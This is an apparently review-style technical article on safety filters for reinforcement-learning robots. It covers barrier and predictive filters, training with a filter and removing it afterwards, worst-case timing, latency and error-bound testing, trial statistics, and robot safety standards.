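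The time steps cause a subtler problem. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² from 0.14 m/s stops after 0.14 s. If the simulation has a point only every 0.1 s, the closest approach appears to come at 0.1 s. The filter then calculates that an extra 1 cm/s of speed reduces clearance by 1.0 mm, when the true reduction is 1.4 mm. Knoedler and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the points and take its minimum, which removes this error in the braking example and greatly reduces it in general.

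The filter departs most from the proof in how it handles disturbances. The theory requires checking the worst of all possible disturbance sequences, but the quadcopter's filter checked only 64 sampled ones. The sampling deliberately includes extreme values, which are often the most dangerous. But if the disturbance changes randomly from step to step, the pushes partly cancel out. A steady push in one direction, such as from a constant thrust error, might be worse than anything in the sample. Knoedler and colleagues state that the filter is robust only to the sequences it samples.

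### Six paths with and without the allowance

For the hardware test, Knoedler and colleagues used a Crazyflie that followed position targets with its own onboard controller. The filter's model was much simpler and treated the quadcopter as a point whose acceleration the filter could set directly. They represented the difference between the real quadcopter and this model as an unknown acceleration within fixed bounds.

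Knoedler and colleagues say that designers can estimate such bounds from data, but they do not give the values they used on the quadcopter or explain how they chose them. Another group would have to measure the model error of its own robot before applying the method.

The filter ran at 100 Hz on a laptop and simulated 5 s ahead. The experimenters generated six random paths and placed a round obstacle where the paths were most concentrated. The quadcopter avoided the obstacle on all six paths when the simulation included disturbances, but hit it on all six when the same filter used a single undisturbed simulation. This difference is unlikely to be chance, and since the allowance for disturbances was the only thing changed, it is the clearest hardware evidence here that model error can make a barrier filter fail. The test is weaker evidence that the robust filter is reliable, because six flights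 without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

Those flights used α(h) = 5h, which lets a 20 cm margin shrink at up to 1 m/s. With α(h) = h, the limit would be 0.2 m/s. When the experimenters lowered α far enough, the quadcopter stopped colliding even with the filter that lacked the allowance, because that filter began to correct it much earlier. The robust filter was safe at every setting they tried. Avoiding collisions at one value of α therefore doesn't show that a filter accounts for model error.

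### Would a reinforcement-learning policy do as well?

None of these robots ran a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Their commands came from MPC planners, an LQR and randomly generated paths. As with PACS, the source of the commands wouldn't matter for safety if the barrier and the model were exact.

With a learned or sampled barrier, safety also depends on which states the robot visits. The ground robot's planner was already set up to keep the robot away from obstacles, so it may also have kept it out of states where the network was wrong. The quadcopter tests are closer to using a policy that does little to avoid obstacles, since their nominal commands took no account of them.

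A policy trained with the filter could run into the filter's errors more often than an LQR, which doesn't adapt to the filter. If the network underestimates the distance needed to turn at a certain heading, a policy that earns more reward for arriving sooner may learn to approach obstacles at that heading as a shortcut.

The success rates are even less likely to carry over. In simulation, some LQR flights avoided every obstacle but ran out of time because the controller could not plan a route around them. A learned policy might find a route, or the filter's corrections might push it into unfamiliar situations, as happened with the CBF filter on the block-sorting arm.

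## Training through the filter, and removing it on the robot

A policy trained without a safety filter may perform badly once a filter starts changing its commands. The usual remedy is to run the filter during training too, so the policy learns with the corrections it will get on the robot. In theory, this does not reduce long-run performance if the filter is permissive enough. In flight tests on a small quadcopter, training with the filter improved tracking, though only slightly compared with training on a well-chosen penalty. Some researchers remove the filter after training. A humanoid trained this way climbed stairs and walked around obstacles, but without the filter it had no formal guarantee of safety.

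### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an idealised filter does not limit how well a policy can ever do its task, although researchers often assume that filters do. This "perfect" filter uses the largest control-invariant set that contains no failures. It replaces any command that could take the robot out of that set and passes every other command unchanged.

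During training, the filter counts as part of the environment. If the policy proposes command a in state s, the robot executes φ(s,a), and the learning algorithm receives the next state and reward that result:

$$s'\sim P\big(\cdot\mid s,\phi(s,a)\big),\qquad r_\phi(s,a)=r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big).$$

This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with different dynamics, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on this one.

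The proof compares the best policy in the filtered problem with the best policy that never fails. A policy that never fails proposes only commands that the filter passes, so it earns the same reward with or without the filter. The best filtered policy therefore does at least as well as the best safe one. It can't do better, because all the commands it executes are safe. The two optimums are therefore equal, and a policy within ε of one is also within ε of the other.

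The theorem covers policies that train and run with the same filter, but not policies that have a filter added after training. If the shortest route to a goal crosses a forbidden area, a policy trained without a filter may learn that route and then get stuck at the boundary when the filter blocks it. A policy trained with the filter has to find a way around, as Thumm and Althoff's shielded arm did in simulation.

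The theorem also describes only the end point of training, not how long it takes to get there. Its convergence result assumes an algorithm that is known to converge, and algorithms that use neural networks generally are not known to.

### The perfect filter and the filters in the tests

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. A two-wheeled car either drove to a goal among four pillars or followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. The car's observations have more than 40 dimensions, far too many to compute the largest invariant set exactly, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe each state is.

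They built two filters from these parts. The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate. The rollout filter is a form of model predictive shielding in which the fallback must bring the car to a safe stop within a fixed time.

With the rollout filter, the car had no violations in five training runs per task, or 1.25 million steps in total. The value-based filter allowed some violations because of errors in the network, but fewer than either of two methods that trained without a filter. Final rewards with either filter matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. On the circle task, the car with the rollout filter learned fastest and earned the most reward, probably because trying to go faster often led to crashes in unfiltered training.

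Neither filter is perfect in the theorem's sense. The rollout filter is provably safe if its simulation is exact, but it rejects a safe command whenever the learned fallback fails to find a recovery that exists, so the theorem's safety result applies to it but the optimality result does not. The value-based filter can accept unsafe commands as well as reject safe ones.

Another reason control barrier filters fall short of the definition is that they intervene early by design. The braking robot, for example, has to start slowing well before the last point at which full braking would still keep it safe. Even a barrier filter with a very large invariant set, like the one Yun and colleagues learned for their vehicle, therefore changes some safe commands. The size of the set doesn't show how often this happens or how much reward the policy loses as a result.

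### Why a filtered policy keeps proposing unsafe commands

When the braking robot is moving at 2 m/s and is 1.5 m from the wall, its filter gives the same braking command whether the proposal is to hold speed, accelerate at 1 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s². All three produce the same motion and reward, so nothing in training favours the one closest to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

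There are two ways to train with a filter. One treats the filter as part of the environment, as in the Princeton theorem. The other makes it the last layer of the policy and differentiates through it, as PS2-RL and SAFTER do. Under mild assumptions, the best achievable result is the same. But the second approach suffers more from aliasing, where the filter maps different proposed actions to the same safe action. The derivative of the filtered action is zero in the direction of the correction, so a policy that proposes driving into a wall gets no learning signal to do so less. In the first approach, a separate network learns to predict the reward from data. It only approximates this flat region, so its gradient there may not be exactly zero.

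The usual remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. In principle, this doesn't change the best achievable score, because the policy can avoid the penalty by proposing the corrected command itself. But policies explore by adding random noise to their commands, and near a limit this noise triggers corrections, so a heavy penalty can teach the policy to stay farther from the limit than necessary. In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, differentiating through the filter matched or beat the other approach in a range of environments once training included a suitable remedy.

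### Three training changes on a Crazyflie

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured the effects of training with a filter on a Crazyflie quadcopter, first in simulation and then in real flight. They used a predictive filter that plans 0.4 s ahead and looks for the smallest change to the policy's command that still allows a safe plan. They tried every combination of three changes to training:

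- The filter corrects the policy's commands during training.
- The reward includes a penalty of α times the squared size of the correction.
- Each episode starts in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan.

The quadcopter had to follow a figure-eight that went slightly beyond its position limits. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting states, always with the filter on. In simulation, all three changes together gave the best tracking, the fastest learning and the fewest violations during training. The best penalty weight was α = 1. Larger weights made the commands smoother but worsened tracking.

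The researchers also measured how quickly the commands varied from one step to the next. Rapid variation is a sign of chattering, where the policy repeatedly outputs commands that would cross a limit and the filter repeatedly blocks them. The table compares policies trained with all three changes against policies trained without a filter, some of which received a constant penalty for each violation. The figures are for the most favourable α.

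| Compared with training without a filter | Tracking score | Rate of change of commands |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no violation penalty | 7.3% higher | 75% lower |
| Simulation, best violation penalty for each measure | 2.0% higher | 7.8% lower |
| Real flight, no violation penalty | 20% higher | 35% lower |
| Real flight, with violation penalty | 1.5% higher | 7% higher |

Filtered training was clearly better than training that ignored the limits, but only slightly better than training with a well-chosen penalty. Each policy made only five real flights, so differences of 1.5% and 7% could easily be due to chance. The effect can be larger on harder tasks, as it was for the PS2-RL quadrotor, although the policy used for comparison there had trained without any safety penalty.

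The difference in violations during training was much larger. In simulation, 0.22% of steps broke a limit with all three changes, compared with 67% for the best version without a filter. The violations in the 0.22% came from slack variables in the filter. This difference would matter a great deal for a robot that learns on hardware, but the Crazyflie policies were trained entirely in simulation.

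The policies that trained with filtered commands and safe starts reached a score of 200 out of 250 in 2.5 times fewer steps than standard training. But each step took about five times as long with all three changes, so training to that score may have taken about twice as much computing time. In a more detailed simulator that included the quadcopter's internal software, the simulation itself took most of the time, and training without a filter was only 13% faster per step.

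When the researchers switched the filter off in simulation, every policy broke the limits, including those with heavy penalties for corrections. They conclude that the filter should stay on.

Even with the filter on, its proof doesn't fully cover the real flights. The proof holds only if the difference between the predicted and actual next state stays within a bound. The researchers set this bound at 0.0515 (in mixed units of position, speed and angle) because the data contained many outliers, but the largest measured difference was 0.1267, more than twice the bound.

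### CBF-RL: a filter only during training

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the filter to train the policy, then deploys the policy without it. The filter treats the robot as a point whose velocity it can set directly, and the barrier h is the distance to the nearest obstacle. As in SAFTER, a short formula gives the correction. With α(h) = h and an obstacle 0.5 m away, the filter limits speed toward the obstacle to 0.5 m/s and leaves sideways motion unchanged.

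The reward includes a term for the size of the correction,

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|v_{\text{policy}}-v_{\text{safe}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)-1,$$

which is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 for large corrections. A correction of size σ costs about 63% of the maximum. Another term depends on how the proposal compares with the barrier condition.

Yang and colleagues first tested the parts separately on a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They ran each version in 1,000 random environments and repeated the comparison with random disturbances in the robot's motion.

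| Training | Filter on during test | Success | Success with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | yes | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Filter and reward | no | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| Filter only | yes | 98.8% | 96.7% |
| Filter only | no | 38.7% | 36.8% |
| Reward only | no | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Neither | no | 51.4% | 55.0% |

With the filter removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained without one, as action aliasing would predict. Adding the reward fixed most of this. Without disturbances, training with the reward alone worked about as well as the full method once the filter was off, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points could be chance. Training with the filter showed a benefit only under disturbances, where the full method did better by about 4 points.

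On a very simple robot whose motion matched the filter's model, removing the filter from the fully trained policy raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. The rewards may also explain why PS2-RL's quadrotor depended completely on its filter, while SAFTER's policy depended on its filter much less on familiar maps. Training penalized SAFTER's policy whenever the filter corrected it, but gave PS2-RL's quadrotor more reward for following a path that went through the ceiling.

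### The humanoid without a filter

Yang and colleagues then trained walking policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and transferred them to the robot without further training. The policies run at 50 Hz and set target positions for the 12 joints of the lower body. In the obstacle test, an operator's velocity command directed the robot toward an obstacle, and the robot changed its speed and direction to avoid it. A depth camera located the obstacles, which the software represented as cylinders.

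For stairs, the barrier is the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, the vertical face its toe might hit. The robot climbed wooden stairs with 14 cm risers, two outdoor concrete staircases with 14 and 15 cm risers, and indoor stairs with 30 cm risers. On the 30 cm risers, it caught its foot and stumbled when it ran a policy trained without CBF-RL. The stair reward also included changes to foot clearance and a penalty on foot forces, and Yang and colleagues don't say whether the comparison policy had these too.

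They don't report the number of trials or the success rate for any of the hardware tests, so the tests demonstrate only that the approach can work. They also didn't run the same policy on the robot with the filter on, so the tests don't show how much removing the filter reduced safety.

CBF-RL removes the filter partly because humanoids have little computing time to spare. That is a good reason to avoid slow optimisation, but it is weak when applied to CBF-RL's own filter, which needs only a few multiplications. SAFTER's similar correction took 0.10 ms, or 0.5% of the 20 ms between commands at 50 Hz.

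Sensing is a much stronger reason to remove the filter on the robot. The stair filter needs the position of the next riser, which the simulator supplies in training. The physical robot climbs without terrain sensing and relies on its joint and body sensors. Running the filter on board would require a camera or LiDAR and an accurate estimate of where each foot is relative to the stairs. Training with the filter lets the policy benefit from information that the robot doesn't have. This argument doesn't apply to the obstacle test, where the policy already needs the camera's estimate of the obstacle's position. A runtime filter could use the same estimate to limit the velocity command.

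The main objection to removing the filter is that safety again depends on a network that nobody can verify line by line. CBF-RL proves that the filtered point robot stays safe in a simulator with discrete time steps, apart from a small error that shrinks with the step size. But the theorem applies only to motion that the filter corrects, so it doesn't limit what the trained network will do by itself. In an unfamiliar situation, the network may propose an unsafe command, and nothing will stop the robot from executing it.

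A robot can run without the filter and still have a safety proof, but the policy is then restricted in another way. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), the quadcopter's policy can choose only from a finite list of feedback controllers, instead of outputting motor commands itself. The controllers share one certificate, a function used to prove that each of them keeps the state inside the same set. The policy can therefore switch between them in any order without the state leaving the set, although this guarantee holds only under the nominal model.

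### Learning on a physical one-joint rig

The policies in the studies above learned in simulation. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) trained a policy directly on hardware, a laboratory rig with one degree of freedom. Mistakes during training could damage the equipment, so the filter has to work from the first random command.

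Before training, Schäfer and colleagues use model predictive control offline to calculate which combinations of state and command neither break a limit nor take the rig past a "point of no return". During training and afterwards, the filter replaces any command outside this feasible set with the closest one inside it. They report successful exploration and stable learning on the rig.

This is direct evidence that a reinforcement-learning policy can train on a physical system behind a hard filter. But the system is about as simple as a robot can be, and the feasible set is only as accurate as the mathematical model it is based on. In *Integrating Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, three of the same researchers, Schäfer, Rehrl and Huber (2026), tried penalties instead of a hard filter on a simulated one-axis helicopter. They report substantially fewer violations,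 whereas a hard filter is meant to prevent them altogether.

An offline set is appealing because the robot doesn't have to predict anything while it runs. For a single motor, the safe commands in a given state often form one continuous range, so the filter can look up its ends and clip the command to fit. This takes far less than a millisecond on almost any processor.

The computation moves offline, where it grows exponentially with the number of variables if the designer covers them with a grid, as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. A single joint has an angle, a speed and a command. With 100 values for each, there are a million combinations, which take about 17 minutes to calculate at 1 ms each. PS2-RL's quadrotor has ten state variables and four commands. Even with ten values for each, there are 10¹⁴ combinations, which would take more than 3,000 years at the same speed. Parallel computing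 and better ways of describing the set help, but a walking robot has several times as many variables.

Predictive filters like the one on the Crazyflie avoid this calculation. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) explains that they represent the safe set only implicitly, through a plan computed for the current state, so they must solve an optimisation problem at every step. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proposes a compromise in which predictive control guides the policy during training and a filter that needs much less computation stays on at deployment.

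A set computed offline also depends on the limits and model used to compute it. This suits a rig whose end stops never move. If a robot arm picks up a heavier tool or someone puts a box in its workspace, the designer has to recalculate the set or have a suitable one ready. A predictive filter needs only the new mass or the position of the box.

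## What a hardware test would have to measure

PS2-RL's proof assumes that the filter runs without delay and has the robot's exact state and an exact model of its motion. A test on a physical robot would have to measure how far the real system departs from each assumption, and include enough trials to show how often the robot still fails. Two recent papers with hardware demonstrations report very little of this.

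A sensible order for the work is:

1. Time the filter on the robot's own computer, including its slowest decisions.
2. Measure the end-to-end latency.
3. Bound the sensor and model errors, and check the bounds on data that played no part in the design.
4. Recompute the filter's margins with these numbers, then freeze the design.
5. Run the robot with a tether or a net.
6. Add delay, noise, payload and lost messages until the filter fails.
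7. Compare the filter with no filter and with a simple stop rule.

If the designer changes the margins after seeing the robot fail, they need to run new trials, because the old ones influenced the choice of margins.

### What two recent papers report

*FAITH*, published in October 2026, trained a filter to keep every part of a Unitree G1 humanoid out of a protected region that represents a person. Falling over doesn't count as a violation. In simulation, the walking robot stayed out of the region in all but two of 4,096 runs (99.95%) with the filter, and in 80% of runs without it. With a push at the start of each run, it stayed out in 85.5% of runs with the filter and 21.5% without it. A conventional barrier filter reached 84.5% in the push test, and the one-percentage-point difference could be chance at this sample size.

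The researchers show the physical G1 recovering from a light push and, after a stronger push, falling away from a stack of boxes. They describe these demonstrations as qualitative and give no safety statistics for the hardware. They did not measure the effects of LiDAR noise, control latency or communication delay, and they say the learned controller has no formal guarantee.

In *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot jumps across a 25 cm gap. The policy can only walk toward the far side, so a learned filter has to turn its walking commands into a jump and a safe landing. The robot succeeded in 86.9% of 1,000 simulated episodes (95% confidence interval 84.7% to 88.9%). The paper reports the hardware result in one sentence and a series of photographs of a successful jump, and doesn't give the number of attempts. The researchers compared the filter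 with two alternatives, but only in simulation.

A test has to record task success as well as safety. In one of those comparisons, a filter that Oh and colleagues trained only to avoid failures was safe in 85.6% of episodes, almost the same as the jumping filter's 86.9%, but it got the robot across the gap in only 0.8% of them.

### Timing the slowest decisions

A filter that runs 1,000 times a second makes 3.6 million decisions an hour. If one decision in a million takes too long, the robot misses a deadline three or four times an hour. The average decision time would not reveal this, because one 10 ms decision in every million adds only 10 nanoseconds to it.

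*Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) reports average and maximum computation times. In its simulated task, one satellite inspects another. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning controls the inspecting satellite, and a barrier filter prevents collisions and limits the satellite's speed. The researchers timed several filters on four small computers. The table shows how long the filters took to correct random commands on one of these, a radiation-tolerant Unibap iX10. Each row covers 10,000 decisions.

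| Filter | Median | Mean | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier conditions worked out in advance | 0.12 ms | 0.12 ms | 0.40 ms |
| Backup filter, 2 simulated steps | 0.51 ms | 0.55 ms | 0.79 ms |
| Backup filter, 20 simulated steps | 5.6 ms | 5.6 ms | 8.7 ms |
| Discrete-time filter with a nonlinear solver | 8.4 ms | 317 ms | 60,000 ms |

The nonlinear solver usually finished in a few milliseconds, but at least once it ran until it hit the experimenters' 60-second limit. The QP filters' solve times varied much less, which is a good reason to prefer them.

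The neural network that supplied the commands and the fastest filter together averaged 0.15 ms per decision, but the slowest of 10,000 decisions took 2.0 ms. At 1,000 Hz, each decision has 1 ms, so the average used 15% of the available time and the slowest used 200%. If that was the only decision over 1 ms, the 95% interval for the rate of such overruns is from one every 2 seconds to one every 7 minutes. A sample of 10,000 decisions is far too small to estimate the rate more precisely.

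The other three computers were NVIDIA Jetson boards, which many robots carry. On these, the backup filter with 20 steps took 13 to 22 ms on average. PS2-RL's vehicle filter simulates a path of about the same length and takes 0.34 ms on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. The code on the Jetson boards was written in Python and didn't use their graphics processors, so better code might be much faster. Still, a V100 timing is a poor guide to how fast a filter will run on a robot's own computer.

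A hardware test should record the robot's state with every slow decision, because a filter that slows down in dangerous states will be late when the robot most needs it. On one Jetson board, the fastest type of filter never took more than 4.9 ms when the satellite was in a safe state. When the satellite might have been in an unsafe state, the slowest decision took 148 ms, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s would travel about 30 cm. The state may have caused that delay, or the operating system may have interrupted the filter.

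A filter's speed also depends on the commands it receives. In one setting, the nonlinear solver's slowest decision took 17 seconds with random commands but 12 ms with commands from one of the trained networks. Dunlap and colleagues explain that the solver's problem is easier when the proposed command is safe. Timing a filter only with a well-behaved policy could therefore hide the delays that occur when the policy encounters an unfamiliar situation and outputs an unsafe command.

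The first decision after start-up can also be slow, because some software compiles on its first run. On the iX10, one network's first run took 0.79 ms, about 30 times its average. Yun and colleagues timed PS2-RL after warm-up, so the robot would need to make some dummy decisions before it moves.

A timing test can show that long delays are unlikely, but it can't find the true worst case, which Dunlap and colleagues note is often unknown or hard to derive. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one decision in a million is late, the filter has to make about 3 million decisions without an overrun. That takes 50 minutes at 1,000 Hz and almost 17 hours at 50 Hz. The robot's computer should also run its usual camera, mapping and communication software during the test, because these programs compete with the filter for processor time.

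### When a decision comes too late

If the safety filter decides late and no fallback takes over, the robot keeps executing its previous command. This is harmless for a slow robot and a delay of one millisecond. For longer delays, the designer has to set a deadline and decide what the robot does when the filter misses it.

Inside the control-invariant set, a PS2-RL controller can always fall back on the recovery policy's own command, which doesn't require solving the QP. A separate timer, ideally on another processor, would trigger this fallback shortly before the deadline. If the main computer freezes, the motor controller could replay the commands from the last simulated recovery, similar to the stored braking motion in PACS. Replay suits a robot arm better than a quadrotor, which quickly drifts off its path without feedback.

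PS2-RL's solver stops after at most 30 iterations. This limit makes the computation time more predictable, but the solver may stop before its command satisfies the constraints. The quadrotor has 110 inequalities and four command variables, so checking the command takes about 440 multiplications, a tiny fraction of the work of solving the QP. If the command fails the check, the robot can use the recovery command instead. The experimenter should record how often the solver reaches its limit and by how much its answer violates the constraints.

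The fallback needs its own test. The experimenter can freeze the filter for 1, 10 or 100 control periods while the robot moves fast toward a boundary, which is when a mistake in the fallback would do the most harm.

### Measuring the whole delay

An outside camera can measure the total delay between an event and the robot's response, including the age of the filter's information, which the filter's timing records don't show. The experimenter suddenly moves an obstacle into the robot's path, films both at 1,000 frames a second, and counts the frames from the obstacle's movement until the robot's motion changes. The count also includes any delays that nobody thought to log.

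This latency varies between attempts even if every component runs on schedule. With the 10 Hz LiDAR and 50 Hz controller in *FAITH*, an obstacle that appears just after a scan waits almost 100 ms for the next one, and the new scan may then wait almost 20 ms for the next decision. If the scan and the decision both follow almost immediately, the obstacle hardly waits. The margin has to cover the longest delay, which a handful of attempts will probably miss. An obstacle has a 10% chance of waiting more than 90 ms for a scan, so the chance of never seeing such a wait is 59% in five attempts and 4% in thirty.

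A quadrotor under a fixed ceiling has no obstacles to detect, but its estimate of its own motion still lags. To measure this sensing delay, the experimenter can turn the drone by hand, record its true angle with motion capture, and find the time shift that best aligns the drone's estimate with the true angle. To measure the actuator delay, the experimenter can suddenly change the commanded thrust and time how long the drone's acceleration takes to change.

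### Checking the error bounds on new data

The most direct test of PS2-RL's model is to trigger the recovery on hardware from many different states and measure how far the robot strays from the simulated path.

Small errors can add up during a recovery. If a hovering quadrotor's motors produce 5% more thrust than the model expects, it accelerates upward at about 0.5 m/s². After one second, it is 25 cm too high unless the controller has corrected the error. The experimenter should record the true position with a system such as motion capture instead of relying on the drone's own estimate.

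The designer sets the error bounds using one group of runs and checks them on another. Samples from a single flight share the same battery, air and calibration, so splitting them into two groups isn't good enough, and it is better to treat the largest error in each run as one data point. If the next run is like the earlier ones, the chance that its largest error exceeds those of all n earlier runs is at most 1/(n+1), or about 3% after 30 runs and 1% after 99. This is a simple case of conformal prediction, a statistical method that Oh and colleagues mention as a way to check learned filters after training.

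Researchers need to explain outlying errors or enlarge the bound to cover them. In the Crazyflie study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, the largest measured error was more than twice the bound that the filter used. A bound that excludes such errors makes the filter less cautious, even though the errors can still occur.

With the new numbers, the designer recomputes the margins and checks in simulation that the filter always has a permitted command and that the robot can still do its task. For PS2-RL, the designer may have to retrain both networks, as Yun and colleagues did when they added the two walls.

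### Failing safely, then failing on purpose

The forbidden region doesn't have to contain anything solid. The racing drone's box existed only as coordinates, and PS2-RL's 3 m ceiling could also exist only in software, with a net above it. In simulation, the quadrotor rose 0.49 m above the ceiling on average with its filter switched off, so a net at 4 m would leave some room even for unfiltered flights.

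A walking robot can wear a harness on a slack rope. If a load sensor shows that the rope held the robot up, the trial counts as a fall. The rope and any cables also add weight and drag, so the runs that measure model error should use them too.

Once the robot works under normal conditions, the experimenter tests it under worse ones. Software can delay measurements, add noise to the state estimate or drop messages, and extra weights can change the robot's mass. It makes sense to increase one disturbance at a time until the robot breaks a limit, and then to try combinations, because the errors can reinforce each other.

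Suppose the margins cover a delay of 40 ms and the robot's normal delay is 20 ms. If the robot first fails at 60 ms, it can tolerate some delay beyond what the margins cover. If it fails at 30 ms, either the code has a mistake or one of the proof's other assumptions is wrong, and a test at the normal delay would have missed the problem. If it still works at 200 ms, the margins may be larger than necessary, or the task may be too easy to challenge the filter.

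Random disturbances are a weak test, because the most dangerous ones may be rare. In the gap-jumping simulations, a second neural network learned to choose the most harmful pushes of up to 30 N, about a fifth of the robot's weight. Experimenters could search in simulation for harmful pushes or delays in the same way, then reproduce them on the robot.

The test should drop messages in bursts, because a person walking in front of the antenna can block many in a row. If it dropped 1% of messages independently, three in a row would be lost only once in a million. If the robot gets a scan every 100 ms and three in a row are lost, its newest scan can be almost 400 ms old. At 2 m/s, the robot travels almost 80 cm in that time.

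### What to compare the filter with

Running the same policy without the filter shows how dangerous the test is. If the unfiltered robot almost never fails, a perfect record with the filter is weak evidence that the filter prevents failures.

The comparison works best if the versions with and without the filter start from the same states and face the same disturbances. The test then uses only the pairs of trials in which one version failed and the other didn't. If the filter made no difference, each version would be equally likely to be the one that failed. With six such pairs, the probability that the same version failed in all of them would be about 3%. With five, it would be about 6%. Oh and colleagues use this method, called an exact McNemar test, for their simulated comparisons.

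A harder test needs fewer trials. Suppose the filter prevents every failure. If the unfiltered robot fails in 20% of trials, as the simulated humanoid did when it walked without a push, 50 pairs of trials give about a 95% chance of seeing at least six failures. If it fails in 78%, as the humanoid did after a push, 10 pairs give about the same chance.

A simple stop rule is the other useful comparison. Under this rule, the robot approaching a wall would brake fully once its distance to the wall fell to its stopping distance plus a fixed margin, and a quadrotor would switch to the recovery manoeuvre. If the rule is just as safe and the robot completes its task equally well, the QP isn't worth the extra computation. In simulation, PS2-RL's quadrotor tracked its reference much better than one with model predictive shielding, which works much like a stop rule. Delay and model error could change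 that result on hardware.

The experimenter should also measure how severe each violation is, because a simple count treats small and large violations as equally bad. *FAITH* measured severity in simulation for the pushes that made every method fail. On average, some part of the body went 0.15 (presumably metres) into the protected region with its filter and 0.25 without one.

### How many trials are enough

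If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The limit is 10% for 30 trials and 0.03% for 10,000. A couple of failures raise it only moderately. The *FAITH* walking test had two failures in 4,096 runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.15%.

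For a robot that sometimes fails, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true success rate:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 trials on its first real map, so p̂ is 0.733. The formula gives (0.797 ± 0.171)/1.128, or 56% to 86%. The jumping robot's interval was only about four percentage points wide because it was based on 1,000 simulated episodes. If the physical robot had succeeded in 26 of 30 jumps, almost the same rate as in simulation, the interval would be 70% to 95%.

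These formulas assume the trials are independent. PS2-RL's 10,000 safe episodes on each task came from ten trained policies with 1,000 episodes each. A weakness in one policy can affect many of its episodes, so 1,000 episodes from one policy provide less information than one episode from each of 1,000 policies. The usual correction divides the number of episodes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of episodes per policy and ρ is the correlation between episodes from the same policy. With ρ = 0.01, the 10,000 episodes are equivalent to about 910 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to 0.33%. With ρ = 0.1, they are equivalent to about 99, and the limit is 3%. ρ can't be estimated from data without any failures.

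Testing ten policies also provides little evidence about the next one. Even if all ten are flawless, up to 26% of training runs could still produce a flawed policy. This hardly matters for PS2-RL in simulation, because the proof covers any task policy, but on hardware a new policy may visit states where the model is less accurate.

A hundred trials spread over several days, surfaces and robots may be better evidence of how the filter will perform elsewhere than a thousand trials with one robot on one afternoon, which test only a single battery, floor and calibration.

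### Why trials can't certify a robot

Thirty half-minute trials add up to 15 minutes. If none fails, the failure rate could still be as high as 12 per hour.

Safety engineers work with far lower failure rates. ISO 13849, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades these parts by their rate of dangerous failures. Performance level d, a common requirement for robots, means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years for one robot running day and night, or four months for a thousand. Any change to the software could mean starting the test again.

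Engineers therefore rely heavily on analysis. They combine the known failure rates of the components and add redundancy, so that a single fault leads to a safe stop. If each of two independent circuits fails once in 100,000 hours, and a self-test finds any fault within an hour, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. In practice, the two circuits may share a power supply or a design mistake, which can make them far more likely to fail together.

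Running PS2-RL's filter on two computers would protect the robot if one processor broke, but both copies would share any software error. If the model had the wrong mass, for example, both would make the same mistake. Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't look up its failure rate as they can for a relay. Safety standards instead set requirements for how developers specify, write and test it.

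These levels also cover less than a collision rate does, because they describe only how reliably the safety system meets its specification. If the specification is based on a maximum hand speed of 1.6 m/s and a faster hand hits the robot, the safety system may still have worked as specified. Showing that the specification is right requires measurements of latency, sensor error and human motion.

### Standards and European law

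ISO published the current edition of ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, its main safety standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. Neither this standard nor its companion on robot systems covers robots that members of the public can reach.

Legged robots don't yet have their own safety standard. ISO is drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. It will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A committee was still reviewing the draft in June 2026, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that the standard had no publication date. A new edition of ISO 13482, the safety standard for service robots, was also awaiting final approval.

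There is a standard for testing how well legged robots move. 李 (2026), in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, reported its publication for China's state broadcaster on 1 September, citing the national standards authority. It includes tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles, and assesses perception and decision-making. Le Fil Robotique still listed the standard as unpublished three weeks later, probably because it was summarising an earlier guide. The standard could make walking tests easier to compare, but it measures performance and doesn't certify that a robot is safe.

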